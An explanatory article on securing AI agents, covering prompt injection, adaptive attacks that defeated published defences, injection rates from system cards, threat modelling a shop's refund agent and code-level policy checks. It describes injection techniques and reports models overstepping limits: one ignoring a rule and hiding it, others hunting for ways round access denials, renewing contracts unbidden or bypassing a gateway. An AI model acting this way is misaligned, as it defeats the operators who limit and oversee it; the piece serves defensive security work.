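# Treating an AI agent as a security boundary: the minimum security an agent needs before release

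## What an agent is and why its model cannot enforce its own limits

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can choose actions and see their results instead of only answering questions. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers' email, search the web and investigate outages. The surrounding software, called the harness, assembles the text the model works from, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully as a language-model-based system that perceives its environment, keeps state from turn to turn, pursues goals through sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

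The ability to change things matters most for security. A chatbot that goes wrong produces a bad paragraph, but an agent acts with real credentials, so it can send that paragraph to a customer or delete the customer's record. Anyone who releases an agent therefore has to decide which limits must hold even when the model misbehaves, and which component will enforce them.

### One turn of the loop

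For example, an agent might look after the shared inbox of a small furniture company. The company has given it three separate tools for reading email, looking up orders and sending email. An employee types a request to summarise the morning's messages. One turn of the loop then runs as follows.

1. The harness builds the context, which is all the text the model will work from on this turn. It contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, descriptions of the three tools and anything left over from earlier turns.
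2. The model produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it names the email reader and today's date. Nothing has happened outside the model yet, since a tool call is only text.
3. The harness parses the request and runs the function, using credentials that the company issued.
4. The harness adds the result, the text of eleven emails, to the context, and the loop begins again. It stops when the model produces a final answer in place of another tool call.

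At step 3, ordinary code turns text into action. Until step 4, the company and its employee had written everything in the context. Step 4 adds text from eleven outsiders. The outsiders' text is untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written or altered. Web pages, third-party documents and public code repositories are also untrusted content.

Suppose one of the eleven emails asks about a dining table and ends with a line, in white type on a white background, telling assistants that summarise the message to finish with a recipe for lemonade. If the summary the employee receives ends with the recipe, the agent has followed instructions hidden in content it was reading, against the wishes of the person it works for. This attack is called prompt injection. The recipe is harmless, but a hidden line asking for the last fifty messages to be sent to an outside address would work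 in the same way. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a similar example in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, in which hidden text in an email tells the agent to send out all recent internal communications. Hidden text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim.

A language model can treat data as instructions because it receives the system prompt, the user's request and any emails as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers mark the source of each part and train the model to give the operator's words more weight than a stranger's, but this produces only a learned tendency, and no mechanism inside the model stops data from acting as an instruction. Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers dealt with by sending commands and user data through separate channels. Some agent designs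 recreate that separation outside the model by keeping untrusted text away from the part of the agent that plans.

### Two readings of "the agent as a security boundary"

A security boundary separates two levels of trust. A mechanism checks every crossing, and the less trusted side cannot change that mechanism. The phrase has two different meanings when applied to agents.

Some builders rely on the model to enforce the agent's limits. They write in the system prompt that the agent must never send customer data outside the company, and they count on the model's training to make it refuse requests that break the rule. Much of this approach's appeal is that it takes only one sentence to write.

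Others place the security boundary around the whole agent. They treat the model, its context and its plans as untrusted, much as a web browser treats the scripts on a page, and code outside the agent controls which requests get through. The furniture company would then ask what the sending tool permits, regardless of how the model interprets the message.

Security guidance favours drawing the line around the agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes advice by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. "The model is never the control," they write. They want database queries to carry the employee's permissions, so that a record the employee may not see never enters the context and no one can talk the model into revealing it. They call refusing tool calls by default the most critical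 pattern in agent security. Jason Clinton, deputy head of security at Anthropic, which sells models, reaches a similar view. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) points out that more capable models make elaborate prompts obsolete, and a team that used those prompts as controls will lose the controls when it deletes them.

The reasoning behind this advice predates language models. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that sits between programs and the resources they want and allows or denies each request. The part of an operating system that checks file permissions is a familiar component based on the same idea. Anderson required the monitor to run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

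A model fails all three. The model makes the requests, so if it also vets them, nothing stands between the request and the access. It also doesn't take part in every access. Although every tool call starts with the model, one call can launch a script that touches a thousand files without returning to it.

Tampering is even easier, because what a model does depends on its context as well as its weights (the numbers fixed in training), and an attacker can write to the context by getting an email delivered.

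Current models have many billions of weights, and nobody can prove how one will behave on every input. Tests cover only a sample of its behaviour, and their results go out of date with each upgrade. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents. In November 2025 his team moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. The agent found the cause of an outage while the responsible human was still absent, and it asked a second agent with access to the code to write the fix. It had never done this before. A human reviewed the change before it went live, because the review step was outside both agents' control.

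Models also break written rules when no attacker is present. Anthropic found that a near-final version of Opus 5 fetched a web page with a shell command after being clearly instructed not to. The model mentioned the rule in its reasoning, justified ignoring it, and did not tell the user. Such attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but they are more common in tests designed to provoke them. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around a barrier, such as an access-denied error, in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of those cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off its outer safeguards, but 19% is still a poor rate for a security control.

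Code outside the model can meet Anderson's requirements, but not automatically. A rule that allows email only to addresses in the order database takes a few lines of code, so a reviewer can read all of it. However, if the agent can open a shell on the machine that runs its harness, it may be able to edit those lines, and the check is no longer tamper-proof.

Chu also presents a theorem showing that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on incoming web pages cannot detect a false entry already in the agent's memory. The theorem covers only attacks that stay in one layer, and many real attacks cross layers. An injected instruction may enter through an email or through memory, but it usually has to cause a tool call to move money or data, so the tool call is a good place for a check.

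### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

No one has found a reliable way to make models ignore injected instructions. Researchers have published many candidate defences, often reporting attacker success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with attacks tuned to each one. Ten of the twelve target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get past the model's rules.

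The study centres on the difference between static and adaptive attacks. A static test replays a fixed list of known attack texts, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises each attempt based on the outcome of the last. Nasr and colleagues automated adaptive attacks as a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended model, keeps the promising ones and updates the search. They ran versions based on gradients, reinforcement learning and a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the mutations. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

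| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attack examples | Every case tested |
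| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attack examples | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a model drop a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

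The two kinds of test produce very different results. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

The successful texts show why these defences failed. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from its task. One successful attack was written as an access policy that required the agent to invite a new user to the workspace before doing what its own user had asked. Repeating the request does not help against that, because the model is still working to fulfil it. The classifiers missed texts that read like dull company procedure, and a filter strict enough to catch those would also block a lot of ordinary business mail. Against MELON, the search found a text with a conditional instruction for any system that was only summarising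 the file to ignore the rest, so the comparison run did not reveal the attack.

Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human contestants on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the contestants, taken together, in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal may lack. They had large amounts of computing power and many attempts, and in the classifier tests they saw the detector's confidence score after each try. The benchmarks differ between defences, so the figures in the table can't be used to rank the twelve. The base models are also from 2025 or earlier. The study tested whether the defences hold against a determined opponent, as cryptographers test a cipher, and not how much effort it takes to break them. Its results give little reason to trust a near-zero attack success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks. They are not evidence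 against limits outside the model, since none of the twelve defences removed any of the agent's permissions. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for classifiers, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Injection rates in current models

Models have improved a great deal since then. Most of the evidence is in system cards, the reports developers publish with a model to describe how they tested it.

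In November 2025, The Decoder reported that 4.7% of single strong attacks got through Claude Opus 4.5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. The next model, Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. VentureBeat reported from the model's system card that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in one setting. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

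By July, Gray Swan had built a new benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers, using attacks that people had found across 28 scenarios. Anthropic reported that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen attempts. The fifteen-attempt figure was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

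OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September, with an attack success rate of 8.5% within fifteen attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI used a later and larger collection of attacks (1,810, against Anthropic's 1,130). Sol scored seven points worse on it than on the earlier one.

Newer Claude models appear to keep their gains in resisting injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, and Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to that date on the Gray Swan benchmark. The newest pair, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), arrived on November 9. Resistance to injection does not guarantee other good behaviour, though. In tests of coding and computer use without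 production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

The Gray Swan benchmark replays a fixed collection of attacks, so the lesson of Nasr and colleagues applies to it, and Anthropic cites their paper on this point. Its system card for Opus 5 therefore includes tests with attackers that refine their attempts. In the coding test, the attacker got 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 tries (0.56%) worked, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. Classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them cut the number of broken scenarios to 4. The attacker had practised on earlier models, so one tuned to Opus 5 might do better. Anthropic points out that the test could also overstate the risk, because a real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and repeated failures raise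 the chance of detection.

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, with ten tries at each, when the product had all its safeguards on, including a classifier outside the model that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without the safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The first result is therefore better evidence for the checks around the model than for the model alone, although The Decoder presented it as near-immunity. These particular checks are themselves trained models, the type of component that Nasr and colleagues got past. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2% of similar scenarios.

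Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, discusses the same system card in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He holds that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter replied that nobody has proven it impossible and that a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. That may well be right about future models, but anyone releasing an agent now has to work with models that process all text in one stream.

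Improving the model's resistance is still worthwhile. In the browser test without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5, both with extended reasoning, so the outer controls would have had far fewer successful attacks to deal with in the newer model's case. A robust model can also prevent harm that outer controls cannot. The furniture company's agent has to be able to write to customers, so a rule about recipients would not block an insulting reply to a customer. For harmful actions within the agent's permissions, the model's own resistance may be the only defence before a human sees the result.

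### What a baseline promises

A baseline is the minimum set of controls that must work before an agent is released. It limits how much harm a deceived or mistaken agent can do, which engineers call the blast radius, but it does not guarantee that attacks will fail. Clinton describes the aim as risk that is "legible and bounded", and for this reason he regards limits on outbound traffic as the strongest control against prompt injection. An agent under these limits can still be deceived, but it cannot reach an address the attacker controls.

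A baseline also has to keep working when the model changes. Anthropic's incident-response agent found a new use for permissions it already had, so the limits should be based on what the tools allow, regardless of what the current model seems able or inclined to do with them.

The furniture company could reasonably start by replacing the sending tool with one that only saves drafts, and having an employee send them. The lemonade recipe could still appear in a summary, but the fifty messages would stay in a draft addressed to a stranger until somebody read it.

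## Mapping what the agent can read, change and send

A team can't limit the damage an agent could do until it knows what the agent can reach. The usual way to find out is to write a threat model, which describes who might misuse a system, how they would do it and what would result. For an agent, most of the work is listing what it can read, what it can change and where it can send data, then tracing each route by which a stranger's text could lead to a harmful action. A small team can finish this in a day, before it builds any controls.

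### An invented example: the shop's support agent

Suppose the furniture company (an invented example) opens an online shop and builds a support agent. The agent reads customers' emails and attachments and looks up their orders in the shop's database. It runs Python code to calculate partial refunds and to open the spreadsheets that trade customers attach. It keeps notes on each customer and rereads them when that customer writes again. It issues refunds through the shop's payment provider. It has no tool for sending email, so it leaves its replies as drafts for an employee.

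The refund tool can issue up to 200 refunds a day, of up to £50 each, without approval. Larger refunds go to a manager. The agent can therefore pay out up to £10,000 a day (200 × £50) before somebody else has to decide. In the first version of the design, Python runs on the same machine as the harness, with an open internet connection.

### A threat model in a day

The mapping takes a day and requires the developer who wrote the harness, someone who answers customers, and someone who can revoke the company's keys. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends modelling separate components before the whole system, so the group spends the morning writing five lists and the afternoon mapping the connections between them.

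1. List every source of text that reaches the model and, beside each, everyone who can write to it. Anyone with an email address can write to the support inbox. The order database looks internal, but customers fill in their own names, delivery instructions and gift messages, so those fields are untrusted content too.
2. List every tool with the worst thing it can do. Looking up one order is harmless, but the same tool may accept a blank search and return every order the shop has taken. Python can do whatever its machine permits.
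3. List the credentials and what a thief could do with each. The refund tool stops at £50, but the payment key behind it may have no limit. If Python can read the file that holds the key, the £50 limit binds only attackers who go through the tool.
4. List what the agent saves and later rereads. A customer note can contain anything that was in the email it came from.
5. List every destination that data can reach, including the inconspicuous ones. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that a tool can leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. Draft replies therefore belong on this list. If an employee's mail program loads an outside image when a draft opens, the image's address can carry customer data away.
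6. Start from each untrusted input and follow it to each consequential action. Write down which check outside the model would stop an attack on that path, or write "nothing".

The fifth list is easy to get wrong, even for large vendors. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes commercial agents that leaked data through an expired domain still on a trusted list, and through messages that an agent could send only to its own user.

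For the support agent, the sixth step produces a table like this:

| Path | Worst completed effect | What stops it in the first design |
|---|---|---|
| Email to refund tool | £10,000 a day | The limits of £50 and 200 a day |
| Email to order lookup to Python to the internet | A copy of every customer's records | Nothing |
| Email to Python to the payment key | The shop's whole balance with the provider | Nothing |
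| Email to customer note to refund tool, days later | £10,000 a day, from an email nobody is still looking at | The refund limits |
| Email to draft reply to customer | A false promise or an insult in the shop's name | The employee who sends it |

The refund tool is the best guarded part of the design, though it probably worried the team most. The worst paths run through Python, and they exist only because of the other tools and access the agent has alongside it. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination for this reason, and gives the example of a command shell that bypasses other controls once it has unrestricted network access.

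Some paths to harm need no attacker. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. The threat model should therefore record the agent's task as well as its tools. The support agent's task is to resolve one customer's complaint about their own order, so even looking up another customer's order is outside it.

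By the end of the day, every "nothing" in the table needs a named owner. The team should also list the changes that will reopen the threat model. OpenAI's list includes new tools, wider data access and greater autonomy, and OpenAI warns that an update can give a read-only connector write access. Anthropic's experience with its incident-response agent is a reason to add a new model to the list.

### Four questions, and what one limit is worth

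A map doesn't say whether the agent is fit to release. At Anthropic, Clinton and his team put four questions to every proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is the blast radius if it goes wrong? Clinton estimates this as scope times severity.
4. What can the company observe? Investigators need to tell the agent's actions from its user's, in the monitoring system they already use.

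If the answer to the first question is "nothing", Clinton considers the agent-specific risk near zero and advises moving quickly. Otherwise, the answers show where to apply "least agency", his term for granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. He wants the exercise to produce conditions for approving an agent, not just a yes or no.

The incident-response agent passed easily. Clinton's team considered none of the agent's inputs untrusted, because the logs and the chat were the company's own. The agent could not edit or delete anything. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a chat channel that was already restricted. Every action reached the monitoring system within minutes.

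The first answer in that assessment needs checking before anyone copies it, because production logs often contain text that outsiders supplied, such as a username or the web address a browser asked for. Clinton says that these logs held no personal information, but they could still have contained text from outsiders. The third answer also depends on what the team could imagine the agent doing, and they had not imagined it asking another agent for a code change.

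The answers to Clinton's questions are more worrying for the support agent. Anyone can write to it, and it issues refunds, saves notes and runs code using the shop's own accounts. The shop could lose £10,000 a day through the refund tool, and more through Python. The first design keeps no log of tool calls, so the shop would learn of an attack only after losing money. Based on these answers, the shop should refuse to release the agent for now and list what needs fixing.

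OpenAI separates three quantities that the phrase "blast radius" tends to blur. The reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the worst result the agent can bring about on its own, up to the point where someone or something else has to decide. This last quantity is the most useful for setting limits, because a team can often calculate it. For the refund tool it is a multiplication:

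| Limits on the refund tool | Most it can pay in a day without another decision |
|---|---|
| £50 each, 200 a day (the starting design) | £10,000 |
| £20 each, 200 a day | £4,000 |
| £50 each, 40 a day | £2,000 |
| £50 each, 200 a day, £1,000 a day in total | £1,000 |
| £50 each, no daily count, one refund every two seconds | £2,160,000 |

A cap on each refund does very little to limit losses unless the number of refunds is also capped, since software can repeat a small payment all night. If the two caps allow £10,000 a day, the daily count resets automatically at midnight, and nobody looks at the account from Friday evening to Monday morning, an attacker can use four days' allowances and take up to £40,000. If a manager has to restart the count each day, the most an attacker can take over that weekend is £10,000.

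The same calculation also shows which limit would disrupt normal work least. Suppose the shop normally makes 30 refunds a day, averaging £20, for a total of £600. A total cap of £1,000 would then seldom interfere. After a bad batch of table legs, the agent would reach the cap by lunchtime, and a manager would decide whether to raise it.

This arithmetic doesn't work for customer data, because one leak can take every record and no one can reverse it the way a bank may reverse a payment. OpenAI notes that approving an outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent their disclosure by another permitted path. The shop therefore needs to limit both what the agent can read and what it can send. If the order tool returned only the orders of the customer who wrote in, a leak through Python would expose one person's records instead of everybody's.

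### Three properties that should not meet

A faster test is to check which kinds of access the agent combines, regardless of how much it has of each. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls one combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can trick it into collecting the data and sending it out. A single tool can supply more than one of them. A mailbox, for instance, holds private messages and accepts text from strangers.

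Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should not run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

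Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that has all three properties. Its developer could remove A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running the assistant in a test environment with no real data. The developer could also restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That loss has to be permanent because the web text is still in the agent's context.

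The support agent has all three properties and needs customers' email and orders to do its job, so the shop can only restrict C. Willison also thinks outbound communication is generally the easiest to cut, which is why he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT. Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing requests by fixed rules but doesn't keep injections out of what the model reads. The shop can similarly disconnect Python from the internet without losing much. It would still have to deal with refunds, which change state even when outbound traffic is blocked.

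Better models may eventually make the rule unnecessary. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models ran in auto mode, in which an automatic check replaces most of the approvals a user would otherwise give. None of the attempts succeeded, and one Anthropic employee suggested that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that auto mode could catch an ordinary-looking set-up instruction that installs a malicious package. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is good evidence of progress, but it's compatible with attacks working in about 4% of similar scenarios. A shop that keeps a payment key on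 a machine with open network access could lose a lot if one of those attacks worked.

### When two properties are enough for harm

An agent that follows the Rule of Two can still be unsafe, although Meta's original diagram labelled the overlaps between two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to that label, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B can change only things of little importance, such as files in a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

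Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the result now depends mostly on what counts as "sensitive". A team could easily classify a refund tool as a routine action and conclude that an agent with no access to customer records has only A and C. On Ayzenberg's reading, the payment system is sensitive, so the agent has all three. A team can apply the rule correctly only if someone has already considered what each tool can damage, which is the second list in the threat model.

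Even an agent that seems to hold nothing of value can cost its owner money. Software Mansion, a software company, gives the example of an agent that can reach only public data. Strangers can still use it to do their own work while the owner pays for the model.

Removing A doesn't make an agent safe either. An agent with B and C can misunderstand a request and delete the wrong records, and Meta says the rule does not cover mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent with A and B can give its user a false summary. Meta considers this less serious, which is reasonable unless the user approves payments.

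Meta defines the rule by session, but memory can carry untrusted text from one session to another. If the support agent saves a note from a hostile email on Monday and reads it on Thursday, Thursday's session contains untrusted text even if no new email arrives. A team applying the rule should treat saved notes as part of A unless it knows they came from a trusted source.

### Where the tests disagree

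Applied to the first design, the three tests all find fault, but they ask for different repairs:

| Test | Finding on the support agent | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton's four questions | Anyone can write to it, and the shop can't see what it does | Logs, narrower tools and a small trial before wider use |
| OpenAI's three measures | The tool can pay out £10,000 a day; the loss through Python has no set limit | A lower daily total; no route from Python to the key or the internet |
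| Rule of Two | It has all three properties, so it may not run unsupervised | Approval or reliable validation for every refund |

The three methods give different answers once the shop has made the obvious repairs. Suppose Python has no network connection and no access to the key, the tool pays at most £1,000 a day, and every call goes into a log. By OpenAI's measure, the remaining refund risk is £1,000 a day, which the owner might accept. Clinton's method would probably lead to approval for a small group of customers. Under the Rule of Two, the agent still has all three properties, so a £5 refund needs supervision just as a £50 one does.

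As a "reliable means of validation", the shop could have code approve a refund when the courier's own record shows a lost parcel and the money goes back to the card that paid. An attacker who controls the email can't change the courier's record or send the money to a different card. A person would review refunds based only on the customer's word, such as a complaint about a scratch. This design follows the rule without sending every refund to a manager, who might well stop reading them before long.

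The Rule of Two is the best of the three tests for a first look because it takes a minute and exposes the most dangerous designs. It doesn't distinguish a £1,000 problem from a £2 million one, so the limits should come from the maximum completed effect. Only Clinton's fourth question covers whether anyone would notice.

### The OWASP lists as a completeness check

A team that draws its own map will miss the kinds of attack it has never heard of. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, publishes one for agents called the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The list drew on more than 100 contributors and a review board with members from NIST (the US standards agency), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute (OWASP, 2025). Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, reproduces the names of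 the ten risks, which carry the codes ASI01 to ASI10. Sorting the risks by the control that addresses each one makes the gaps in a design easier to see.

| Control | Risks it answers | How the risk could look in the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy checks on tool calls, with narrow credentials | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An email talks the agent into refunds, or the payment key allows more than the tool does |
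| Approval screens that show the real action | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A manager approves a refund because the agent's explanation sounds sure |
| Sandbox | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Python runs code that came from an attachment |
| Checks on memory writes | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | A false note records that the shop owes a customer money |
| Static analysis and review of dependencies | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An update to a Python package contains malicious code |
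| Verified messages between agents | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None yet, because the shop has one agent |
| Logs, rate limits and a way to stop the agent | ASI08 Cascading Failures; ASI10 Rogue Agents | One wrong belief about a courier strike sets off 200 refunds |

Goal hijack is in the first row because no known control reliably prevents it, and a policy check limits what a hijacked agent can do. Some of the risks also arise without an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts and excess privilege among the causes of tool misuse. Dynamic testing has no row because it checks whether the controls in every row work.

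For each risk on the list, the team should write either a path from its own map or a reason why the risk doesn't apply. A team with only one agent can leave out ASI07 until it connects a second. OpenAI's similar table of failure classes includes tampering with the controls and audit records, which doesn't appear in the names of OWASP's ten risks. The support agent's list needs that entry because its Python tool runs on the same machine as the harness.

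OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for applications built on language models, whether or not they act as agents. In the edition published in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026), Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. The term covers harm that becomes possible when developers give a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says the project tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says the experts' judgement matched the incidents most clearly on Excessive Agency.

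OWASP keeps prompt injection in first place, although it would not make the top ten by incident numbers alone. OWASP says teams defend against it so heavily that few clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible but hard to check, since the count would also be low if attackers preferred easier methods. Some cases may also be recorded under another heading, because a company that loses data will often report the leak without knowing what caused it. A team with a day to spend doesn't need to know why the count is low, because cutting excess permissions reduces the damage from both injected instructions and honest mistakes.

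Unbounded Consumption, which rose from tenth to sixth, is uncontrolled use of the model that can interrupt a service or run up its owner's bill. It is easy to miss if the map covers only money and data. If the support agent costs the shop 20p in model fees for each email it handles, a stranger who sends 10,000 emails overnight costs the shop £2,000, even without obtaining a refund.

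## Checking every tool call outside the model

The support agent's refund tool needs a policy check, which is code outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates each tool call before it runs. Suppose a customer named Dana Okoro writes that a £35 lamp never arrived. The agent reads her email, looks up order 4417 and produces a tool call to refund £35. Her email is honest, but the next one may contain a hidden instruction to refund other people's orders. The shop can't reliably spot such instructions, so it puts every refund through the same checks.

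### One refund, from tool call to payment

The harness first parses the call against a strict schema, which lists the allowed fields and the values each may take. The refund tool accepts an order number, a whole number of pence and one of four reasons. The parser rejects any call with a missing or extra field. The schema has no destination field because refunds always go back to the card used for the payment.

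Requiring amounts in whole pence prevents a subtle bug. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a policy check called ScopeGate, whose early prototype let through an amount of "NaN" ("not a number"). A check for whether NaN is greater than the limit always returns false.

A well-formed call may still be unauthorised, since an attacker's account number looks much like a supplier's. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three popular toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent can see, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain's default code changed the payout account to one the attacker had chosen, while ScopeGate refused the identical call. The audit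 covers particular versions, but a team using any toolkit should assume it has to add this check itself.

Next, the harness adds which agent is calling, for which customer, and on what task. It takes these facts from a task record that it created when Okoro's message arrived and that the model cannot edit. Senders' addresses are easy to forge, so the shop should open a task only for mail that passes its provider's sender checks or, better, for messages from a logged-in web form. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) goes further and requires a cryptographic signature on every message from a user. Each signature works once and expires after five minutes by default, and every tool call must cite the latest verified message. The shop could do this for its employees, but its customers don't have signing keys.

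The policy check then compares the call with the task record and the shop's own data:

```
function check_refund(call, task):
    try:
        if (task.agent, call.tool) not in POLICY:     return REFUSE
        if task.expired:                              return REFUSE
        order = order_database.read(call.order)
        if order.customer != task.customer:           return REFUSE
        if call.pence < 1:                            return REFUSE
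        if call.pence > order.paid - order.refunded:  return REFUSE
        if call.pence > 5000:                         return ESCALATE
        if courier.status(order) != "lost":           return ESCALATE
        if not daily_limit.reserve(call.pence):       return ESCALATE
        return ALLOW
    on any error:
        return REFUSE
```

The first test refuses any tool that isn't listed, so the policy denies by default. The last two lines also refuse the call if there is a crash or missing data. Okoro's refund passes every test because the order is hers, she paid £35 and the courier's record shows a lost parcel. A hidden request to refund a stranger's order fails the customer test, and a £35 claim for a scratched lamp goes to a person. The reserve step checks the daily total and sets the money aside in one operation. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could both pass the check and spend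 the same remaining £40.

This check has to run on every call. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a customer-support agent that checked its permissions only at start-up and reused the result for later calls. An attacker who compromised one of the agent's components could therefore call account-management functions without a new permission check. The attacker then reached the agents that handled billing and refunds.

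An allowed refund goes to a small refund service that sits in front of the payment provider and checks again that the refund is authorised. The service rereads the order, because an employee may have refunded the lamp by phone a minute earlier. It also enforces its own daily ceiling of £1,000, so an extra zero in the policy file can't raise the day's total above that. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and gives payment thresholds as an example. The service also sends the provider a unique reference for each refund, so if the connection drops and the harness retries, the provider can recognise the repeat and pay only once.

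When the check refuses a call, it should return a short reason so that the model can correct a mistake. The reason could also help an attacker, so Mellafe Zuvic tested this by feeding ScopeGate's reasons back to an attacking model for 40 rounds. None of the model's 29 unauthorised calls got through. This was a small test of the author's own system, but explaining refusals is less risky with fixed rules than with a filter that depends on wording.

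But the agent should not be able to keep trying indefinitely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that one interviewee refused several permission requests and saw the agent continue another way. The shop can end the task after three refusals and pass the customer to an employee.

### Where the check has to run

A policy check can't stop tool calls that bypass it. Kodathala connected two agent runtimes to an external gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The models carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools, without contacting the gateway.

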